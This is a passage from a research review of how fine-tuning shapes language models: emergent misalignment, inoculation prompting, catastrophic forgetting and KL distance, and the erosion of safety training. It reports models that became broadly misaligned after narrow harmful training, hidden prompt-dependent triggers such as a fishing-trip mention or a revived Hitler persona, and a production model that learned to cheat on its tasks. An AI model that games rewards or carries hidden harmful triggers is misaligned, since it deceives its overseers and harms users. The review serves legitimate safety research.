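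Fitting the predictor requires the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so this isn't yet a forecast. The activations may also mostly identify the kind of question, and some kinds leave more room for a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that the original model can't fully determine the scores, since fine-tuning it on different datasets leads to different scores.

Training also shifted two prompts' activations in more similar directions when those activations had overlapped beforehand. At a middle layer, the overlap between a test question and the training prompts explained 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26%. The effects of training on bad financial advice may therefore spread most to questions that the model already represented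 similarly to the training prompts.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested whether ordinary training could find the narrow solution by luck. The researchers trained one model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules (29, according to the workshop abstract), which set how the size of the training steps changes during a run. No run fitted the training data as well as another while being clearly better aligned. On test sets of 200 or more questions, the largest such advantage in alignment was 1.5 to 4.1 points on a 100-point scale. Lower training loss generally meant more misalignment. This fits the finding that the narrow solution needs an extra term in the loss, but the experiment covered only one model and one dataset, and all the schedules may have led to the same solution.

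### Varying the share of misaligned pretraining data

A more direct way to test the role of pretraining is to change the pretraining data. Doing this with a large language model would be very expensive, so *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) used a model the size of GPT-2 small and an artificial language. Each prompt was a sequence of symbols that stood for a series of steps, and each task had two valid answers. In the easiest task, one answer was the last step and the other was the first. The researchers arbitrarily labeled one answer aligned and the other misaligned.

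They pretrained four models on data in which 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the answers were misaligned. They then trained each model to give the aligned answer everywhere, and finally trained it for eight steps on misaligned answers to one task in one domain. The table shows how often the models then gave misaligned answers elsewhere.

| Task used in the final training | 32.5% misaligned pretraining data | 100% misaligned pretraining data |
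|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 15–18% | 15–18% |
| Hardest | About 7% | About 15% |

The pretraining mix made almost no difference on the easiest task, but on the hardest task the spread of misalignment roughly doubled. The spread also rose from 20% to 37% as a share of the misalignment on the trained task and domain, so more effective final training doesn't fully explain the increase.

The spread increased only on the hard task, which suggests that the share of misaligned examples in pretraining isn't all that matters. Askin and colleagues suggest that a model needs more exposure to the misaligned answers to a hard task to form representations that carry over to other domains. In a related experiment, misalignment spread further on tasks that the model had learned well. Because there was only one model for each pretraining mix, the increase on the hard task could partly be chance. The labels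 also have no moral content, so the experiment can't show whether pretraining on human writing about villains, for example, makes broad misalignment more likely.

### How broad is broad?

Estimates of how far misalignment spreads depend on whether the test changes the task or the domain. Besides their experiments with the artificial language, Askin and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary chat models on harmful responses in one of three domains (medicine, finance and sports) and one of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Changing the task reduced misalignment much more than changing the domain did. A model trained to give bad medical advice also gave bad financial advice, but it was less likely to write misleading summaries. The pattern was stronger in the artificial language. In one experiment, misaligned answers to the trained task rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in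 all five domains, including one almost unrelated to the training domain. On the other tasks, the increase ranged from about zero to 78 points.

Standard tests can also miss misalignment that depends on the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%. With the same system prompt, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes containing poison. This model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

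Researchers also disagree about whether adding harmless data prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement to the length of the test prompts. Longer prompts substantially changed the measured rates of misalignment in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The paper also identifies a region of the model's activations that predicts which harmless data will work. Rewriting the data to fall in that region reduced misalignment in both models.

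### Inoculation prompting

Another way to limit the spread is to keep the bad examples in the training data but change their prompts. In inoculation prompting, a developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior during training and removes it afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrated this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with or without an instruction that explained one of the two traits. They then tested the model with a neutral prompt.

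| Trait that the training prompt asked for | Answers in English capitals | Answers in Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 0% |
| Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Capital letters | 0% | 96% |

The model mostly learned the trait that the prompt hadn't asked for, but the result is sensitive to wording. When the test prompt no longer asked for concise answers, the figure fell from 75% to 35%.

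The same method works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that had each caused it. With each dataset, misalignment fell substantially, but the model still learned the narrow behavior, such as writing insecure code. One dataset contained only harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used the method to reduce emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in production RL, where the model had learned to cheat on its tasks. They also report that Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude.

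Inoculation may also explain why Betley and colleagues earlier found no broad misalignment when users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. The code was the same, but the request gave the model a harmless reason to write it.

### Does the prompt work by lowering surprisal?

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the bad behavior less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the effect of the prompt as a difference in log-probability:

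gain = ln π(y | x, inoculation prompt) − ln π(y | x, neutral prompt)

Here π is the model before training, x is the user's request and y is the training response. The gain is the surprisal that the prompt removes. If the prompt raises a behavior's prior probability from 0.001 to 0.5, the minimum KL needed to reach 95% under that prompt falls from 6.36 to 0.49 nats.

To test the explanation, Tan and colleagues first trained a model to speak German when the prompt said "You are Alice" and Spanish when it said "You are Bob", so that otherwise uninformative prompts predicted the language. They then trained it on German answers. When those answers came with a neutral prompt, the model began to speak German even as Bob. When they came with the Alice prompt, which already predicted German, it still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, training with the Alice prompt also made the model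 speak German as Bob.

This is good evidence that expectation matters. The last comparison isn't quite fair, though, because a model that skipped the first stage had never learned that Bob speaks Spanish. In a similar experiment, predicting capital letters in the prompt had a weaker effect than telling the model to use them.

A meaningless string in the training prompt did not reduce emergent misalignment from insecure code, and neither did a prompt that closely resembled a successful one but didn't mention the bad behavior. These results count against the main alternative explanation, that the model just learns to behave badly whenever the training prompt is present, because any constant prompt should then reduce misalignment.

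Dubiński and colleagues measured the role of surprisal more directly. They collected deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions from five models and ranked the answers to each question from lowest to highest surprisal under the model to be trained. They then trained on each rank separately, using a prompt that described giving wrong answers as a game in both training and testing. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 0.2% with the first rank to 8.7% with the fourth, then fell to 7.4% with the fifth. In Qwen3-32B, it rose from 2.7% to 15.8% over the first four ranks.

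Without the inoculation prompt in training, surprisal mattered much less. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18% to 25% of the time at every rank, with a slight downward trend. High surprisal therefore doesn't cause broad misalignment in general. The results suggest that inoculation works better when the response is less surprising given the prompt. However, the ranks also differ in wording and in which model wrote the answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the surprisal of the bad behavior.

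A model usually assigns higher probability to its own answers than to another model's. In similar experiments, training models on their own answers helped two of three, as measured by their rates of misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt.

| Model | Trained on another model's wrong answers | Trained on its own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
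| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

Qwen3-32B did benefit in another test, where a stricter filter made the other model's answers less like its own. The rates in that test were 11.5% and 2.3%.

A model can pick up a preference for owls from number sequences written by a model that has that preference. Tan and colleagues could prevent this with a prompt that expressed love of owls. A prompt that expressed hatred of owls also worked, but one about loving birds did not. The meaning of the prompts can't explain this pattern. Surprisal could, if any mention of owls makes those number sequences more likely, but testing that would require a direct measurement.

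### Prompts that bring the behavior back

Inoculation can leave much of the behavior in the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Asked its name in the format of those 90 answers, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten gave that answer at most 1% of the time when tested without the instruction, but the rate was close to 100% when the test included it, far higher than without inoculation. The instruction does little to make Hitler in particular more likely, so most of the surprisal probably remained, and the model learned to associate the persona with the prompt.

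Other prompts could trigger the persona, including a request to be funny when roleplaying and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. The effect varied widely between training runs. When the inoculation prompt was instead about answering like a well-known person from the 20th century, the persona disappeared in every run and returned only under prompts very similar to that one.

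*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same weakness when the inoculation is an invented word. Every cue containing the word raised misalignment, and negating the prompt or replacing the word with a synonym often did too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that best restore the behavior have activations closest to the training prompt's, although this is only a correlation. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with a frozen adapter that produces the unwanted trait during training. The basic version strongly suppressed the trait, but the model kept less of the wanted behavior than with inoculation prompting.

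These findings are consistent with the 75% to 90% reduction at Anthropic, which was measured without the training prompt, on models that learned from their own responses and reasoned before answering. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, including reasoning in the training data also lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt, from 6.3% to 3.1%. When MacDiarmid and colleagues used SFT on rewritten transcripts instead of RL, misalignment remained, especially on tasks where the model acts as an agent. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test RL, so it is unclear how often similar prompts would bring back misalignment in a model inoculated during RL.

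## What KL distance says about forgetting other abilities

Training a model on one task can damage unrelated abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT improved the skills it targeted but lowered scores on general abilities, such as following instructions, by an average of 33.2 percentage points. If forgetting grows with the distance a model moves, training it to adopt a distant behavior could also do more damage to its other abilities. Most of the experiments below start from a chat model, so that is the reference model unless stated otherwise.

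### RL and SFT at equal success

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on math problems, chemistry questions and tool use, one task at a time. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. RL used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. SFT used the same prompts with correct demonstrations from other models, such as DeepSeek-R1 for math and GPT-4o for chemistry. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks in areas such as common sense, factual knowledge and coding. They tested the robot on opening and closing drawers.

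A model may forget less simply because it learned less, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. At the same success rate on the new task, RL models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while SFT models lost much more. The gap was widest in math, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop in other abilities. Using models with 7 or 14 billion parameters did not improve SFT's trade-off on the chemistry questions.

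### An experiment with many correct answers

Finding out what predicts forgetting takes many more runs, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a small image classifier. They first trained it to label both clothing and handwritten digits. A digit label counted as correct if it had the right parity, so "0" was a correct answer for a picture of a 4. They then fine-tuned the classifier on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at labeling clothing.

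As in Dymetman's toy models, many answer distributions are fully correct on this task, but some lie much further from the reference model than others. One of the SFT datasets labeled every even digit "0" and every odd digit "1", while RL rewarded any label with the right parity.

The researchers fitted a quadratic curve of forgetting against each measure of change. They computed the output measures on images from the new task.

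| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(reference \|\| trained) | 0.96 |
| KL(trained \|\| reference) | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Activation change, two norms | 0.52 and 0.55 |

RL runs and SFT runs with different labels all fell on about the same curve of forgetting against KL distance. The size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly, since some large changes caused no forgetting and some small ones did. RL's weight updates looked unusually sparse only because of rounding in 16-bit training. With 32-bit numbers, the sparsity disappeared and performance was identical.

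Many of the points are checkpoints from the same runs, and both KL and forgetting tend to rise during training, which probably inflates the fit. But weight change also tends to rise, and it predicted forgetting much less well.

In the language models, a quadratic fit of forgetting against KL(reference || trained) on the new task had an R² of 0.71, so the relationship was still strong but noisier.

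The best evidence that KL matters came from changing the SFT labels. The new labels for each image were sampled from the always-correct distribution closest to the reference model. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off. Forgetting therefore depended on the distribution the model learned, not on whether the algorithm was SFT or RL.

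The paper defines these ideal labels using KL(reference || labels), which is infinite for any always-correct distribution if the reference gives wrong labels some probability. For a target accuracy just below 100%, though, the distribution that keeps the reference's proportions among correct answers minimizes KL in both directions, so the choice of direction doesn't affect this test.

### Why RL tends to stay close

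Shenfeld and colleagues attribute RL's smaller KL to on-policy training. On the chemistry questions, they compared GRPO with a simpler on-policy method that only reinforces correct answers. They also compared SFT with SimPO, an offline method that learns from incorrect answers as well as correct ones. Both on-policy methods caused less forgetting and a smaller KL than the offline ones, and learning from incorrect answers made little difference.

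The theoretical argument repeats two steps. The first samples from the current model and keeps only the correct responses, which gives the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL(new || current). The second moves the model toward that distribution. Under certain assumptions, repeating these steps converges to the always-correct model with the smallest KL(trained || reference). The KL that best predicted forgetting is in the opposite direction, KL(reference || trained).

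The theorem assumes a pass-or-fail reward and a finite set of responses. The models that training can reach must form an exponential family, such as the models obtained by adjusting a separate score for each response, and one of them must always be correct. Neural networks don't generally form an exponential family, and a softmax model can approach perfect correctness but never reach it. Each round of training must also fit the successful responses exactly, or with errors small enough that their total over all rounds stays finite.

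Ordinary RL takes a small step each round instead, which can favor answers that are already common. Suppose a model with one score per response gives two correct answers probabilities of 40% and 20%. Each policy-gradient step raises a correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so the more common answer gains faster. By the time the model is right 95% of the time, the two answers have probabilities of about 77% and 18%. KL(trained || reference) is then 0.38 nats, while the minimum at that accuracy is 0.33. RL therefore ends up near the minimum-KL solution but doesn't reach it, which fits the finding that SFT on the ideal labels did better.

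### Protecting old behavior

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but they explained it differently. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They measured forgetting on the tasks each model wasn't trained on, as well as on competition math and two safety tests. With Llama 3.1 8B, SFT on general knowledge gained 11.1 points on that task but lost 38.5 elsewhere, while GRPO, an RL method, gained 14.6 with no loss elsewhere.

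Their explanation concerns the KL between the trained model and a target distribution, not the reference model. RL with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL, KL(trained || target), while SFT minimizes the forward KL, so one might expect RL to abandon old behavior more readily. In a simulation where the model was a single bell curve, RL did lose more of its overlap with the old behavior than SFT for the same gain on the new task (0.70 versus 0.64).

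The result reversed when the model started with two bell curves, one of them already covering the old behavior. RL moved the other curve onto the new task and left the first largely intact. SFT took probability from the first curve and lost 0.12 of the overlap. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model, which already has many kinds of behavior, is more like the two-curve case.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, proved a version of this. When old and new outputs don't overlap, SFT on new data alone minimizes

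KL(new data || model) = −ln(1 − β) + KL(new data || model's new part)

where β is the probability the model gives to its old behavior. The first term is smallest at β = 0, so training removes the old behavior even if the model represents it perfectly. In their analysis of RL, the target includes the old behavior, so RL has a reason to keep it. SFT does too if a share of its data comes from the old behavior. Some of the difference therefore comes from the choice of target, not from the direction of KL.

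The two-part picture also leaves out that old and new abilities usually involve different prompts. Answers about chemistry don't compete with computer code for the same probability, so training on chemistry can damage coding only through shared weights. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin et al., 2026) shows how this can happen in a simple classifier that can express each answer in several styles, such as "4" or "four". SFT on correct answers also teaches the teacher's preferred style. Because the same weights process every prompt, that preference can raise the score of a wrong answer on an old task. RL rewards every correct style equally, so a model that starts with no style preference never develops one. Under the paper's conditions, SFT causes errors on a task the model had mastered, while RL causes none.

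### Larger KL without more forgetting

Chen and colleagues also measured KL(reference || trained), using 100 evaluation examples per task. They tested ordinary SFT, which uses a larger model's answers, and "Self-SFT", which uses correct answers sampled from the model before training. Each cell gives the average drop on other tasks in percentage points, followed by the KL.

| Model and training task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
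|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

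GRPO had the smallest KL and the smallest drop in every row. But in four of the six rows, the SFT variant with the larger KL forgot less than the other. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52. KL predicts forgetting especially poorly across tasks. After GRPO on Countdown, Qwen had a KL of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points, while after Self-SFT on general knowledge it had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points. Response length may explain part of this mismatch, because KL adds up over tokens.

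The Self-SFT results also complicate the lesson from the digit experiment. Correct answers sampled from the original model come from the closest always-correct distribution, so they are the language-model equivalent of that experiment's ideal labels. Yet training on them often produced a large KL and severe forgetting. Raising any behavior to a rate of 95% requires a KL(reference || trained) of at most 3.0 nats, so most of the KL in the SFT columns must be unnecessary for learning the behavior. A likely reason for the excess is that the model memorized the few answers it saw for each prompt.

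When SFT used answers newly generated at the start of each epoch, it matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. This supports the view that fresh samples, not the penalty, protect old abilities.

### Does SFT have to forget?

The strongest challenge to both explanations is that SFT may cause little forgetting with better settings. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on a tool-use task with different learning rates and batch sizes. A gentler configuration scored only 1.03 points lower on the new task than an aggressive one but retained 9.27 points more on the model's other abilities. They also changed the settings for Chen and colleagues' worst case, Llama 3.1 8B trained on general knowledge,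 and SFT then matched GRPO's score on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

SFT gained 34.6 points on the same kind of chemistry questions used in *RL's Razor* and lost 1.4 points on other tasks. This conflicts with that paper's finding that high accuracy on these questions required substantial forgetting, even in a 7-billion-parameter model. *RL's Razor* tried a range of settings, but no learning rate below 10⁻⁵. The gentler SFT runs may have had a smaller KL distance. If so, they would fit the idea that KL predicts forgetting, while still showing that on-policy training isn't necessary to avoid it.

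On-policy training still helped on a harder task, questions from the US bar exam. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation, a method from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) that combines demonstrations with on-policy training. The model generates its own answer, and a copy given the demonstration supplies the target probabilities for each token. With forgetting limited to at most 3 points, SFT gained 7.3 points on the bar exam and self-distillation gained 18.5. Neither weight change nor training loss was useful for predicting which runs would forget badly.

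On-policy training doesn't guarantee retention either. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on math, science, tool use and coding in turn, using either GRPO or a related form of self-distillation. Self-distillation first raised the math score to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, the self-distilled model's math score had fallen to 34.4%, while the GRPO model scored above the original in every category tested. When the teacher copy was updated quickly, the self-distilled model collapsed after the third task. A teacher that changes during training can reinforce its own mistakes at every token, even when the current model generates all the text.

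Forgetting also depends on the choice of demonstrations. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared a smaller Qwen model with a Gemma model, both trained on answers from Qwen3-32B. The Qwen model forgot much less than the Gemma model, and it beat the RL models on a test of difficult science questions. The answers were probably closer to what the Qwen model already produced, although the two models also differed in other ways.

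### How well KL predicts forgetting in practice

KL predicted forgetting much less reliably in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026), which trained chat models on new documents. For two models and two sets of documents, the paper correlated KL on the training domain with forgetting in instruction following and in math. The eight correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.54, with five positive and three negative. Each compared only a few training methods, so the individual figures are very uncertain, but they give little support to a general law relating KL to forgetting.

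Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that an RL model kept more of its earlier abilities than an SFT model despite a larger KL(reference || trained). The RL model also kept 68% of the attention heads that the original model used for chemistry questions, compared with 52% for the SFT model. This is weaker evidence against a link between KL and forgetting than it seems, because they measured KL on the old tasks instead of the new one, used only one model, and started RL from the SFT model.

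*GFT* (2026) uses average KL on the training data as a proxy for forgetting, which assumes the relationship that these studies dispute. Padmanabhan and colleagues' own method trains a model to predict the end of a passage without seeing the beginning, by minimizing the KL from a frozen copy that does see it. Among Qwen2.5-7B models that lost no more than about 5 points on each of three key abilities, this method scored 44.2% on new facts, compared with 36.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. Adding a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning helped only in some cases, so how training uses KL matters as well as how large the KL is.

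A clearer pattern in their results was that the abilities that had improved most during post-training (math, coding and instruction following) usually fell most. Across tasks, the correlation between the earlier improvement and the later loss was 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. Both quantities use the chat model's score, so random error in that score would inflate these correlations, but the losses in instruction following were often large.

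### The route or the destination?

Comparing SFT and RL on the same task can't show whether learning behaviors further from the base model's prior causes more forgetting. The minimum KL for a given success rate is the same for both methods, so any difference in their KL at that rate comes from how each method reached it. A direct test would use one method to train behaviors with different prior probabilities to the same success rate, then compare the damage to other abilities.

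A few results hint that forgetting depends on how far the new behavior is from what the model already does. In Chen and colleagues' two-curve simulation, RL also began to cause forgetting when they moved the new task further from the model's starting point. Padmanabhan and colleagues generally saw more forgetting after training on invented news that contradicted what models knew than after training on biomedical documents. Qwen2.5-7B's math score fell by 25.4 points after training on the news and 14.8 after training on the biomedical text. Before training, the model had answered 15% of the questions about the news correctly, compared with 70% of the biomedical ones. But the two datasets also differed in size and style, so distance may not be the cause.

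Forgetting may not increase steadily with the distance between tasks. Wang and colleagues compared the text of each training task with that of the benchmarks. After self-distillation, scores mostly improved on the most similar and most different benchmarks, and the largest losses were on moderately similar ones. They suggest that a partly related task is close enough for training to affect it but too different to benefit.

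## Whether further fine-tuning undoes trained behavior

Further training can damage unrelated abilities and weaken behaviors that earlier training instilled on purpose, such as refusing dangerous requests. Ji and colleagues (ACL 2025) argue that trained behaviors weaken because language models are elastic, meaning that a tuned model tends to return toward its pretraining distribution when someone trains it further. They use "resistance" to mean that moving a model away from its pretraining distribution is harder than moving it back, and "rebound" to mean that the more alignment training a model has had, the faster it returns when later training pushes the other way.

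### Models as compressors and springs

Ji and colleagues treat training as compression, because a model's summed losses on a dataset are also the length of a code for that dataset. They represent a dataset as a tree in which each response is a path of zeros and ones and each branch is weighted by its frequency. A model of limited size can learn only the top layers of the tree. When it learns from several datasets, it learns one combined tree in which each dataset is weighted by its size.

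Their theorem considers a large pretraining dataset D₁, a much smaller alignment dataset D₂ and an even smaller later dataset D₃. As D₃ grows, the model's compression of the other two datasets changes at rates that satisfy

rate for D₂ ≈ constant × (|D₁| / |D₂|) × rate for D₁

where |D| is the size of a dataset. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, a little later training should disturb the model's fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

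Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair puts the same force on both, so the softer spring stretches more. Dataset size plays the part of stiffness, and the change in KL plays the part of stretch:

force ∝ |Dᵢ| × change in KL(model || Dᵢ)

The analogy to a stretched spring is imperfect because a spring returns by itself when released, while a model's weights don't change until someone trains the model again.

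The theorem accounts for data volume but not for a response's distance from the base model's prior, because it assumes that the datasets are independent and have the same spread of probabilities. It also describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas real models are trained on them one after another. The order must matter, because otherwise a small SFT dataset could hardly change a model already trained on trillions of tokens.

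The theorem also gives only the ratio of the two effects, both of which can be tiny. In the proof, the change for the alignment data is proportional to |D₃|/|D₁|. If the alignment data is a thousandth the size of the pretraining data and the later data is a tenth the size of the alignment data, the change is 0.0001 times a constant. The sign of the change is also a problem. The theorem's measure is a constant minus the compressed length, so it rises when compression improves, and the theorem states that it rises for both datasets. Read literally, this means that later training improves the model's fit to the alignment data, although Ji and colleagues interpret the rise as a loss. The case for elasticity therefore depends on their experiments.

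### Is it easier to go back?

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models for one pass through a dataset, saving a checkpoint after each third. They generated answers to new prompts with each checkpoint. They then trained later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' answers (backward) and earlier checkpoints on later checkpoints' answers (forward), and compared the training losses. The table gives the results for Llama2-7B.

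| Fine-tuning data | Backward, 2 to 1 | Forward, 1 to 2 | Backward, 3 to 1 | Forward, 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 0.159 | 0.202 | 0.167 | 0.235 |
| Truthful answers | 0.191 | 0.207 | 0.201 | 0.254 |
| Safe answers | 0.273 | 0.281 | 0.285 | 0.288 |

The backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons across models, datasets and pairs of checkpoints, though some gaps were as small as 0.0002.

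The consistency is impressive, but the two losses come from different sets of answers, and some answers are easier to predict than others. Part of each loss is a floor that training cannot remove. If the floor was 0.150 for the first checkpoint's answers and 0.193 for the second's, losses of 0.159 and 0.202 would both be 0.009 above the floor, and neither direction would be harder. It would be fairer to subtract the floors before comparing the losses, or to compare how many training steps it takes to match each set of answers.

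Backward training may also be easier because it returns the model to a state it has already passed through, which forward training does not. This would make it easier to go back after any kind of training, whether or not that training had led away from the pretraining distribution.

### Does more alignment training mean a faster fall?

Ji and colleagues tested for rebound by training Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The examples were favorable and unfavorable movie reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. Models with more positive training started the negative training with better scores, but their scores worsened faster and ended up worse than those of the other models. The researchers attribute the steep early decline to rebound while the model is far from its pretraining distribution, and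 the later slowing to resistance once it is close.

Ordinary learning also produces a steep drop that levels off. The negative examples teach the opposite behavior, so the model would move toward it even if pretraining exerted no pull. Models that start higher also have further to fall, but that doesn't explain the more surprising result, which is that they finished lower.

The decline was also faster at first in larger models (Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (TinyLlama checkpoints after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). A smaller set of tests with 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens showed the same trend. The TinyLlama comparison is the best evidence that data volume matters, since the checkpoints differ in amount of pretraining but not in architecture. But a model with more pretraining may learn faster from any new data, including negative examples.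 The effect also appeared when negative training came first and positive training second, so it isn't specific to good behavior.

### Driving and rebound forces

Huang and colleagues explain reversal using the mathematics of a single training step. Let S be the probability that the model's response is aligned. They split the change in S into a driving force, which depends on the new training data, and a rebound force, which depends only on the model's current responses. For responses of one token, and assuming that training on one token doesn't affect the scores of others, the formula is

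change in S = η × S(1 − S) × (drive + rebound)

drive = Σ pᵢaᵢ − Σ pᵢbᵢ

rebound = (1 − S) × Σ bᵢ² − S × Σ aᵢ²

Here η is the learning rate and pᵢ is the frequency of token i in the new data. Token i makes up a share aᵢ of the model's aligned responses and bᵢ of its other responses. The driving force is positive if the new data resemble the model's aligned responses more than its other ones. Each sum of squares measures how narrow one kind of response is, and equals 1 when all responses of that kind are identical.

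Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 90% of the time and spreads its other responses evenly over 100 tokens. Suppose also that the new data overlap with neither the refusals nor the other responses, so the driving force is zero. If the model always uses the same refusal, the rebound force is 0.1 × 0.01 − 0.9 × 1, or about −0.90. If it uses ten refusals equally often, the force is about −0.09. The model with one refusal loses its refusals about ten times as fast, although both start with the same refusal rate.

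The formula has no term for the base model. Without a driving force, the score stops changing when S × Σ aᵢ² equals (1 − S) × Σ bᵢ². If both groups of responses are equally narrow, this happens at S = 0.5, even for a behavior that the base model showed 1% of the time. In this simple case, the "rebound" makes the model less confident in its current behavior but doesn't return it to the base model's behavior. The full version weights the terms by how similarly the network treats different examples, so pretraining can still affect the result through those weights.

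The theory covers SFT with limited data and assumes that the similarities between examples stay fairly stable during training. Huang and colleagues can't measure the forces in a real language model, so their experiments test only whether models behave as the theory predicts.

### Misaligned models revert too

Huang and colleagues trained base models, after a warm-up on general instructions, in stages of 8,192 examples each. Models trained on safe answers quickly returned to their original level of safety when they were then trained on unsafe ones, however long the first stage had lasted. Models trained on bad advice also reverted when trained on good advice, losing most of their misalignment within a few steps. The two experiments used different learning rates and scores, so they can't show which behavior reverts faster, but they do show that further fine-tuning can undo both safe and misaligned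 behavior.

To test the effect of narrowness, the researchers trained models on four kinds of safe answers to the same harmful requests: one stock refusal, ten stock refusals, ordinary answers from another model, and those answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on narrower data reached a lower peak in safety. They also lost safety faster in the next stage of training, even when compared at the same safety level. This held whether the next stage used unsafe data or general instructions unrelated to safety.

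The test with general instructions isn't fully neutral, because it used the same dataset as the warm-up and may have returned the models to data they had already been trained on. But all four groups had the same warm-up, so this overlap doesn't explain why narrower training wore off faster. The stock refusals may also have differed from the other answers in length and content.

These results suggest that developers can make a behavior more durable without changing how far it lies from the base model's prior, because narrowness is a property of the training run rather than the behavior.

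### Why a full reversal isn't a full return

Huang and colleagues tested whether later training returns a model to its starting point, so that it has to relearn a lost behavior from scratch. They added a third stage that repeated the first, starting from the checkpoint where the model's score was closest to its original level (within 0.5 percentage points for safety and sentiment and 3 points for misalignment). Models with longer first stages relearned the behavior faster, although all of them started the third stage with nearly the same score.

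The table shows the average log-probability per token of the first-stage data at these matched checkpoints for one set of Gemma-2-2B runs.

| Steps in the first stage | Safe answers | Positive movie reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | −1.376 | −3.000 |
| 128 | −1.152 | −2.893 |
| 1,024 | −1.041 | −2.874 |

After 1,024 steps of safety training and its reversal, the model's safety rate was back to its starting value, so the minimum KL for that rate was zero. But not every value matched the top row again. The model still gave each token of the safe answers 0.335 nats more log-probability than the starting model did, or about 34 nats over 100 tokens, so the way it distributed probability among responses had changed.

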